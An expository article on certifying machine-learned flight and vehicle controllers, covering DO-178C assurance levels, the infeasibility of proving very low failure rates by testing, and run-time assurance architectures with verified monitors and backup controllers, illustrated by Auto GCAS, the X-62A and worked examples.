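# Certifying learned controllers with simple verified safety layers

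## Why learned controllers are hard to certify

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by repeatedly taking measurements, choosing an action and carrying it out. A thermostat can run this loop slowly, but a digital flight control computer runs it ten times a second or faster. The controller chooses actions by following a policy, a rule that maps each situation it can be in to an action. Engineers used to write nearly all policies by hand. Computers now find some of them through optimisation or machine learning, and these can outperform handwritten ones. They are also harder to approve for use where lives are at stake, because the usual evidence of safety depends on a person having written the policy. One response is to add a safety layer, a small piece of conventional logic that blocks or replaces the learned controller's dangerous actions and that engineers can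 inspect and prove correct.

Aircraft collision avoidance offers an example of each kind of policy. A hand-written policy might include the rule "descend if the other aircraft is above and less than 25 seconds away". Anyone can read that rule and question the 25-second threshold. For an optimised policy, the designers write a model of how aircraft move and set a penalty for each bad outcome, such as a collision or a needless alert. A computer then calculates the best action for every situation. ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS II, uses a policy produced this way. It scores every possible advisory to the pilot in the current situation and issues the one with the highest score. Nobody wrote the individual scores, but people can inspect the model and penalties used to calculate them.

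*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses HCAS, an open-source research system modelled on an early ACAS X prototype. The HCAS neural network receives inputs such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft and the time to closest approach, and its output selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Training adjusts thousands of numerical weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained weights are the policy, but an engineer who reads them can tell almost nothing about when the aircraft will turn.

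### From hazards to tested code

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes certification as the scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. In aviation, the argument starts from hazards. Authorities approve computers and their software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if each function were lost, or if it malfunctioned or acted unintentionally, which is often worse.

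The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the answers into five severity classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) pairs each class with a probability that the agency ordinarily accepts, and adds that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Severity also determines the software's design assurance level, from A for the worst effects down to E for none. The level sets how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code. The table's objective counts come from Rushby and are for the 1992 edition, DO-178B. Its test coverage comes from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

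| Worst effect of a failure | Accepted probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Level | Objectives (DO-178B) | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 | Every decision, both ways |
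| Major: significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 | Every statement |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 | Every requirement |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | None | Nothing |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Rushby reconstructs it by supposing that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of those hundred conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, then each may have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but the figure is still used.

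Once the hazard analysis reaches a piece of software, engineers set its requirements and then show that the code meets them. For traceability, they link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they link each stretch of code back to a requirement. This reveals missing functions and functions that nobody asked for. DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning level by level in *Explicate ’78*. At level D, the argument runs from system requirements to high-level software requirements to the executable code. From level C upward, it adds a stage of low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Holloway and Graydon also observe that the entire argument depends on the system requirements being right.

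Test coverage enforces the same discipline. Suppose a program issues an alert if another aircraft is closing, is within 25 seconds and is at a similar height. Statement coverage requires a test in which the alert code runs. Decision coverage requires tests that make the combined condition true and tests that make it false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. This takes at least four test cases. Rushby argues that coverage is only partly about thorough testing. Because developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, they can reach full coverage only if the requirements distinguish cases about as finely as the code does. Any code that no requirement reaches shows up as a gap.

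He also asks why more evidence of correctness should support a lower failure rate. Each hazard has a tolerable failure rate, but the objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels only require more evidence of it. He thinks the most promising answer is that the evidence supports a different claim, that the software contains no faults at all. Such software never fails, and extra work raises confidence that the software is fault-free. In 2011 he wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record, although the flight control software largely did what its requirements specified and the requirements were at fault.

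### Where trained weights break the chain

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel put a neural network through as much of this process as they could. Their hypothetical system finds and classifies airport signs in a camera image, so it belongs to the sensing step of the loop, but the certification problem is the same. They imagined three uses for the network, with identical weights in each. If it only triggers a voice that reads the signs to the pilot, a failure is minor and level D suffices. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it needs level B or A.

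Researchers found that a network can meet the objectives at level D. They wrote requirements for the network, treated the training images as part of those requirements, had colleagues review both, and tested the result. They used 500 flight simulator frames covering four airports and added about 50 frames from real cockpit videos for testing. Average precision was above 99%, against a requirement of 95%.

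From level C upward, they call two steps problematic, the structural coverage of the code and the low-level requirements. The program that runs a neural network is short and mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same lines run whatever the image. A single image can therefore cover nearly every statement while giving almost no evidence of how the network will treat the next one. Low-level requirements are a problem because no document explains what an individual weight is for, or what would go wrong if it were larger. Tracing the code back to requirements doesn't expose unwanted behavior either, because any unwanted tendency left by training is spread over weights that also do useful work, rather than confined to a line of code that matches no requirement.

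Treating the training data as requirements only partly solves this problem, because an example specifies the behaviour for a single input, whereas a written rule covers every case it describes. This network accepts images of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, and there are more than 10 to the power of 118,000 possible images of that size. With 500 examples, the behaviour on the rest depends on how the network generalises. The argument that a component probably contains no faults also doesn't apply when its specification tolerates one missed or misread sign in twenty.

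Engineers can specify the conditions in which the network is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. Dmitriev and colleagues include several such conditions in their requirements, with numbers chosen arbitrarily for illustration: normal lighting, clear visibility, and a sign less than 75 metres away and no more than 20 degrees to either side. Engineers can use the domain to decide what data to collect, and operators can use it to judge when not to rely on the system. But because "clear visibility" describes the weather and the network receives only pixels, somebody still has to show that the images represent the domain, including rare conditions, and that the system behaves sensibly at the domain's edges.

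Christensen and colleagues judge that conventional development assurance can support a few machine-learning applications up to level C but is insufficient above that. European and US authorities are still writing rules for the higher levels.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can trace a controller's behaviour to requirements, the natural substitute is to operate the system for long enough and count the failures. Aviation has already moved away from this approach for ordinary software. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers therefore supplement testing with requirements, reviews and traceability, but a learned controller whose behaviour can't be traced has to fall back on testing.

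How much would testing have to prove? Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is then

$$P(\text{no failure in } N \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda N}.$$

If λ is so high that the probability of N hours without a failure is below 5%, a tester who sees no failures in that time can reject that λ with 95% confidence. The boundary is where λN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after N failure-free hours, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft would need 10,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

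Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), gave the classic statement of this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the average test time before the first failure for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. It is 1,141,550 years for one unit and still 114 years for 10,000 units tested at once. They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

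Much of their paper rules out possible workarounds. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another workaround is to test faster than real time, but this helps only when a system handles few inputs per hour and each takes little time to test. Flight control does not meet these conditions.

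Redundancy helps less when the redundant programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million inputs, and a vote among them decides, two will fail together about three times in a trillion, provided that they fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs; the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. At very low failure rates, nobody could detect the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail jointly once in ten million, a thousand times more often than independence would suggest. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. This matters for learned components because Dmitriev and colleagues list dissimilar redundant networks among the possible remedies for level C, and there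 is at least as much reason to expect shared mistakes from networks trained on the same images.

Retraining adds another difficulty. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a trade article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, mentions it as an open certification question. The 3/N bound applies only to the version that flew the hours. A retrained network is a different program, so strictly its count starts again at zero.

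Testing is still useful. Rushby's fleet would log three million hours in ten years, and if it had no failures in that time, this would support a failure rate of one in a million per hour. That fits reliability researcher Bev Littlewood's conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". But one in a million is a thousand times higher than the target rate for catastrophic failures, and no plausible test programme can close that gap.

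### Assuring a small part

Butler and Finelli considered two responses to this problem, accepting lower reliability or giving up on measuring it, and liked neither. Changing the architecture is another option, because the reliability a component needs depends on the system around it. Rushby's lecture slides, *Aircraft Software Certification*, give the example of a system that would need level A if it stood alone. Developers may be able to build it to level C instead if they add a level A monitor. Using the same arrangement for a learned controller during operation is called run-time assurance.

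The monitor is attractive because it can be small. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof becomes tractable only when designers plan for it from the start, and that reliability analysis needs few interacting parts. A trained network does not easily meet either condition, but a monitor with a few dozen written requirements can meet both, and its developers can trace and test every line. The learned controller can then be as large and opaque as its designers like, as long as the safety layer prevents the dangerous outcome whatever the controller does. This is demanding, because the monitor has to detect danger while there is still time to act, and whatever takes over has to work from the situation the learned controller has left behind.

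## The monitor, the switch and the backup controller

Suppose a neural network flies a small delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area. Ten times a second, the drone's computer reads the sensors and sends a command to the motors. Run-time assurance places four conventional parts around the network: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a backup controller.

The input manager collects the readings and checks whether they are consistent. If satellite navigation shows that the drone moved 40 metres in the last tenth of a second, while another sensor gives its speed as 15 metres per second, one of the readings must be wrong. Only data that pass such checks go to the other safety parts. The network may use any sensors, including a cheap camera that nobody has assured.

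The network then produces a command, say a sharp left turn. Meanwhile, the safety monitor compares the drone's position and speed with a trigger threshold, set far enough inside the permitted area to leave room for a recovery. This check tests only whether the backup controller can still recover the drone, so the monitor doesn't need to evaluate the left turn itself. While the drone is within the threshold, the monitor selects the network and the switch passes the left turn to the motors. Once the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects the backup controller and the switch passes on that controller's command instead, perhaps a turn back towards the middle.

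The backup controller can be crude. In ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, the backup controller ends the flight if the aircraft crosses the boundary, so that it never passes over a populated area.

### Which parts need assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021) is the aviation standard for this design. It calls the learned controller the "complex function" and the backup controller the "recovery function". A complex function can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf car component. The other four parts must be assured to the level required by the safety assessment of the whole system.

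In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the working group that drafted this edition. The safety parts need the same assurance level as the job the learned controller does. If that job requires level A, so do the input manager, monitor, switch and backup controller. Designers also have to keep the learned controller's output from corrupting those parts, since a malformed message that crashed the monitor would disable the protection.

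### From Simplex to F3269

The design predates the present interest in neural networks. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, in a paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run. In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), Sha applied it to aerospace, using a simple, highly assured controller to protect a complicated one that performs better. Nagarajan and colleagues report that researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the name run-time assurance in 2013, and that Schierman and colleagues extended the design in 2015 to several backup controllers and several levels of control, from steering one aircraft to planning a fleet's mission.

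The architecture also came from flight research at NASA. Hook and Skoog recount in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* how engineers who had built automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters restructured the software to fit any aircraft, then added monitors for other hazards, such as leaving a permitted area. The FAA took an interest, and ASTM formed a working group to turn the architecture into a standard. ASTM published the first edition, F3269-17, in 2017.

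That edition assumed that nobody would certify the complex function. It advised designers to keep the backup controller's commands as simple as practical and to avoid false alarms, which undermine users' confidence. If the backup controller had to step in repeatedly during one mission, designers could take this as a sign that the complex function was not working properly. The 2021 edition allows run-time assurance to replace or supplement conventional assurance. It defines each part's duties as follows.

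| Part | Duty under F3269-21 |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Validate the incoming data, check their consistency and pass only assured data to the other safety parts |
| Safety monitor | Continuously evaluate the complex function, the larger system or both, and select which controller's output to use |
| Switch | Deliver the one selected output |
| Recovery function | Generate outputs intended to keep the larger system in a safe state |

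The new edition also introduces coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every condition in which the learned controller is to operate must have a monitor that can detect the controller's misbehaviour and a backup controller that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the developer has to build it or forbid operation there, so the safety layer limits where the learned controller can be useful. For example, if the drone's backup controller depends on satellite navigation, which is unreliable between tall buildings, the drone must not fly there, however well its network handles such streets.

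The designer sets the bounds that the system must not exceed, and ASTM treats any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. A developer cannot blame a crash on a bad command from the network, because the safety layer is there to handle bad commands.

### Copies, anomaly detectors and pilots

Run-time assurance is different from the voting between redundant computers that aircraft have long used. Voting protects against a fault in one copy, but three copies of a network with the same weights will make the same mistake on the same input, so voting won't catch it. Separately trained networks may still fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. A backup controller does a simpler job than the learned controller, so it can use a different and much shorter method. The drone's backup controller only has to turn the drone around and doesn't need to find the quickest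 route to a customer.

A learned anomaly detector is a model that estimates whether an input resembles the training data or whether a network's output is uncertain. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) suggests such detectors as possible additions to a monitor. They are poor substitutes for a monitor because a network can steer towards a wall in a corridor that closely resembles its training data and can behave well in an unfamiliar one. The detector is also usually another trained model, so it has the certification problem that the safety layer was meant to avoid.

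A human override comes closer, and F3269-21 permits a person to serve as the recovery function. In an example that an FAA specialist contributed to the standard, a learning autopilot has two backups: a conventional controller, and then a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. But a person needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act, so the trigger threshold has to allow for that time. The person may also fail, which is why the best-known example that has flown is designed to protect the aircraft when its pilot does.

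### What NASA's proof establishes

Once the pieces are simple enough, engineers can prove that they work together. At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, did this for the Simplex pattern in PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They modelled the running system as

$$\big((?M;\ m_{\tau,M}(\alpha))\ \cup\ (?\neg M;\ \beta)\big)^{*}$$

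Here α is the vehicle under the learned controller and β is the vehicle under the backup controller. M is the condition that the monitor checks, and "?" means that a run continues only if the condition after it holds. If M holds, α runs for at most a time τ before the next check; otherwise β runs. The star means that this repeats any number of times.

Let S be the safety property, such as staying a given distance from a wall. The theorem says that S always holds if the designer can prove three things, using a handover condition G that the designer chooses:

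1. The system starts in a safe state, in which M or G holds.
2. From any safe state, every monitored run of the learned controller ends in a safe state, and if M no longer holds there, G does.
3. From any state in which G holds, the backup controller keeps the system safe however long it runs.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second item, because the learned controller can do harm between checks. For example, a vehicle may start at rest at a distance L from a line it must not cross. The learned controller can accelerate it at up to A, and the backup controller brakes it at the same rate. Slagel and colleagues proved such a system safe when the time between checks is √(L/A). If L is 100 metres and A is 4 metres per second squared, that is 5 seconds. At full acceleration the vehicle covers 50 metres in that time and reaches 20 metres per second, and it needs the remaining 50 metres to stop.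 The researchers discovered this requirement while working on the proof.

The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its acceleration, so it applies equally to a neural network and a random number generator. However, the limit A must hold whatever the network commands, for instance because the motor can deliver no more. In the model, the monitor also receives the vehicle's position and speed without sensor error. The paper does not address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry, so a developer still has to show that the real vehicle, sensors and code match the model.

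A follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, added rules for handing control back to the learned controller and applied them to drones. One example is close to the delivery drone above. The learned controller may fly anywhere inside a circle, and a warning ring around it gives the backup controller room to turn around. The ring has to be as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus the diameter of its turn. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second, half a second between checks and a turning radius of 60 metres would need a ring 130 metres wide. The example ignores height, and its equations don't include wind.

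Its rule for regaining the monitored condition is weaker than the safety rules, because it shows only that some run of the system restores the condition, not that every run does. A drone could therefore be provably safe and still spend much of its flight under the backup controller.

### Two prototypes with neural networks

Nesti and colleagues built the pattern twice, for an inverted pendulum and for a small wheeled rover. In each, a thin layer of software called a hypervisor divided a single chip's hardware between two isolated domains. The neural network ran under Linux in one domain. The other ran the monitor and the backup controller and had sole control of the motors, so a crash or cyberattack in the Linux domain could not reach the motors directly.

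The pendulum stands upright on a rotating arm and falls within moments if nothing corrects it. The network that controlled it had 769 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm had tuned in simulation. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated a single number from the pendulum's angles and speeds. A number below 1 meant that the state was in an estimate of the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can still restore balance. When the number reached 1, the backup controller took over and kept control until the number fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the backup controller restored its balance, and the network resumed control.

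The monitor's calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds. The full loop through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 samples, within the 4-millisecond limit. Because timing on the Linux side is uneven, the monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time and can treat a late command as a fault.

NASA's second condition requires the monitor to test a prediction of the next state, because a bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. This prototype's monitor tests only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the omission, which they made because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also sampled states along the edge of the estimate, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the backup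 controller failed, but they say that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

The rover drove along a corridor about 2 metres wide, using a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The monitor used only the lidar readings, which it reduced to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As obstacles came nearer, the backup controller capped the speed first at 1.5 metres per second and then at 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The team found these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

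In another test, the researchers simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover reached the end of the 20-metre course without an emergency stop, but it weaved, came close to the walls and repeatedly triggered the speed caps. This result is only partly reassuring, because part of the safety argument depended on the network, which the design treats as untrustworthy. The researchers had deliberately made the side zones small to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor, reasoning that the network's output could never exceed 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit. The tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they are demonstrations and do not establish a failure rate.

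### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used this pattern since 2014 in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which detects when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and recovers it. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. In Auto GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the learned controller. The monitor would work in much the same way with a network, because it evaluates the aircraft's flight path and needs no information about the pilot's intentions.

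As Hook and Skoog describe it, the system senses the aircraft's motion and predicts the path it would follow if an escape manoeuvre began, allowing for uncertainty. It scans a stored map of the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected position and simplifies this into a profile of the ground. It then compares the escape path with the profile to calculate how long remains before the manoeuvre must start. The system predicts the recovery as well as the current course because a jet diving at a mountain is safe as long as it can still pull up.

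When that time runs out, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre. As the aircraft headed for the ground, the system rolled it upright and began the climb, and the pilot woke and pulled up harder.

The collision-avoidance system waits until the last instant to act because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. In Air Combat Command's list of design requirements, the rule that the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow comes before the requirement to prevent collisions. Acting late leaves a smaller safety margin but makes the system more acceptable to pilots, who can also override it.

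Published counts of the ground collision avoidance system's saves differ. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, on an undated page that describes deliveries planned for 2019 and 2020 as still to come. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The saves are good evidence that the monitor and the manoeuvre work in real emergencies, but they cannot confirm the 98% without a matching count of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

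### Learned agents on the X-62A

Learned controllers began flying the X-62A VISTA in late 2022. The aircraft is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. In September 2023, controllers that had learned to dogfight through billions of simulations flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot, as part of the Air Combat Evolution programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

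In the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), safety pilots on board could disengage the learned controller without relying on it, but never had to during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA (2023) also reported having a safety pilot on board for the first flights, which had no major problems but differed in some ways from simulation.

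The aircraft had automatic monitors as well as a safety pilot. An older briefing, USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, shows these monitors alongside the pilot's disengage control and classes the experimental control system as not critical to flight safety. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the monitors check more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. After a trip, Gray said, "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The safety-trip system's record goes back to the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged for the learned controllers.

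The X-62A had the full pattern, with an automatic recovery first and a person after it. No pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but leaves open how often, if ever, an automatic trip occurred. The learned controllers also had help before live flight, when the team added rules against overloading the airframe that the early simulations had lacked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

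The arrangement let the team change software quickly. Kohler reports that the team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and according to Breaking Defense (2024) it sometimes produced new flight control software within a day. Gray could class every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16, because the case for safety depended on the safety trips and the pilot. If it had depended on each version's flying hours, the team would have had to start counting again after every change.

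## Deciding when the backup must take over

If a monitor switches to the backup controller too late, the backup cannot prevent the accident. If it switches too early, the learned controller runs little of the time and the operator gets little benefit from it. To set the trigger threshold, engineers have to work out which situations the backup controller can still recover the system from.

### Safe states and recoverable states

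A system's state is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that determines how it will respond to the next command. A state is safe if it satisfies the safety rule at that moment, but a monitor must also check whether a later violation can still be prevented. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is safe in the narrow sense, but nothing can now prevent the crash.

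The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on, so the set depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. A backup controller that can swerve may have a larger recoverable set than one that only brakes. The viability kernel is the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve with the same brakes and motors.

The recoverable set is forward invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays there as long as that controller runs. Engineers can prove this without following every possible path. A system can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, so if the boundary is smooth, they need to show only that the backup controller moves the system inward or along the boundary at every point on it. This condition comes from Nagumo's theorem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate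 Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many methods for constructing such sets work by satisfying it.

The basic safety result follows by the same reasoning as NASA's proof, with the recoverable set as the handover condition. Suppose the system starts in the recoverable set, and the switch passes on a learned command only if the system is certain to stay in the set until the backup controller can next take over. The system is then still in the set at each check, whichever controller was running, so it never leaves the set. Every state in the set is safe, so no learned controller can cause the hazard. This result applies to the model of the system, and a later section covers what happens when the model is wrong.

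### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at its maximum rate of 4 metres per second squared. A vehicle that brakes at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 12.5 metres. The robot is therefore recoverable at this speed if the wall is more than 12.5 metres away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar rover as its introductory example.

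The monitor cannot wait that long, because it and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to act. During that time the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the robot covers

$$10 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.3^2 = 3.09 \text{ metres}$$

and reaches 10.6 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 10.6²/(2 × 4), or 14.0 metres. The switch must therefore act when the wall is 17.1 metres away. If it waited until 12.5 metres, the robot would hit the wall at about 6.1 metres per second.

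The threshold also depends on the brakes performing as specified. If they slow the robot at only 3 metres per second squared, a robot that switches 17.1 metres from the wall hits it at about 5.3 metres per second. Designing for the weaker brakes would move the switching point to 21.8 metres, and the learned controller would lose another 4.7 metres of useful space on every approach.

Some of the margin comes from assuming that the learned controller will issue the worst possible command. A robot that holds its speed for the 0.3 seconds needs only 15.5 metres. Phan and colleagues describe monitors that remove part of this extra margin by simulating the command the network actually proposed. Where the outcome is uncertain, a monitor can calculate all the states the system might reach before the next check and test whether any lie outside the recoverable set.

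The developers of the fighter jets' ground collision avoidance system measured how late a recovery must begin for pilots to accept it. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then decided that an automatic recovery would count as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds remaining. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

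### Lyapunov functions

The robot's recoverable set can be written as one short formula, but most systems need a more general method. One is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number. The number is zero at a chosen resting point, and everywhere else it is positive and falls while the backup controller runs. If the number starts at or below 1, it can never rise above 1, so the states with values up to 1 form a forward-invariant set. If all of these states are safe, they are all recoverable.

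Hobbs and colleagues give an example that behaves like a weight on a damped spring. The safety rule is that its position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

$$V = 1.2x^2 + 0.2xv + 1.1v^2.$$

Under the backup controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative except at rest in the centre. The states with V up to 1 form an ellipse inside the square of safe states. This ellipse covers about 69% of the square, but solving the equations of motion shows that the controller keeps the weight safe from about 94% of the square. A monitor that used the ellipse would intervene in many states that were still recoverable.

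The method needs equations for the system and a fixed backup controller. For linear systems, a computer can find a suitable function by solving one matrix equation. For systems with polynomial equations, it can search for one using sum-of-squares optimisation, but Wang and colleagues warn that this scales poorly as the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials grow. The finished monitor needs little computation because it only evaluates a formula and compares the result with a limit, as the pendulum prototype's monitor did.

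### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates where a system can go. In the Hamilton–Jacobi version, a computer finds the best safety margin that any controller could maintain from each state. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest wall, with a negative value if the state is unsafe. Let f(x,u) be the next state after command u. The best margin V then satisfies

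$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}.$$

The best margin is therefore the smaller of the present margin and the best one achievable from the next state. The computer starts by setting V equal to l at every point on a grid of states, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states where V is zero or more form the viability kernel. A backup controller that always picks the command leading to the next state with the highest V can keep the system safe from anywhere in the kernel. To allow for wind or other disturbances, the calculation can assume that they always take the worst value within known bounds.

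Apart from the error that the grid introduces, this method excludes very few recoverable states, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues apply it to a car on a small race track, with five variables for its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. Their grid has about 159 million points, and every further variable would multiply that number. They put the practical limit at about six variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a similar limit and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers normally do the calculation before operation. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes DeepReach, a tool that replaces the grid with a neural network to handle more variables. The network's result is an approximation and must be verified separately before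 a monitor can rely on it.

A version that needs less computation starts from a set of states and calculates forward where one particular backup controller could take them. For some ways of representing the set, the amount of computation grows much more slowly with the number of variables. The computer has to enclose the true set in a simple shape at each step, and the excess accumulates. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice its area, and the next step has to start from that box. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It can cause the calculation to classify a recoverable state as unrecoverable, but never an unsafe state as safe.

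### Checking a stored plan

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids calculating the recoverable set in advance. Its monitor always keeps an already checked list of commands that brings the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. A car's plan might end with the car parked at the roadside, and an aircraft's with the aircraft circling.

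At each step, the learned controller proposes a command and a planner adds further commands to make a complete plan. The monitor simulates this plan. If every simulated state is safe and the system can safely repeat the last command forever, the new plan replaces the stored one and the system carries out its first command. Otherwise, the system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The system stays safe because it starts with a safe plan and the monitor replaces that plan only with another safe one. After the system carries out a command, the rest of the plan is still safe. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the planner, which does the backup controller's job and can itself be a neural network. They still have to verify the monitor, its model of the system and the initial plan. If a calculation takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan.

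Mehmood and colleagues tested this with simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft started around a circle, flew towards the opposite side, and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The planner used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, although the original system was designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks flew alone, but the minimum separation with the monitor was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft and the monitor, the minimum was 1,500.5 feet. That simulation had 240 state variables, far too many for a grid.

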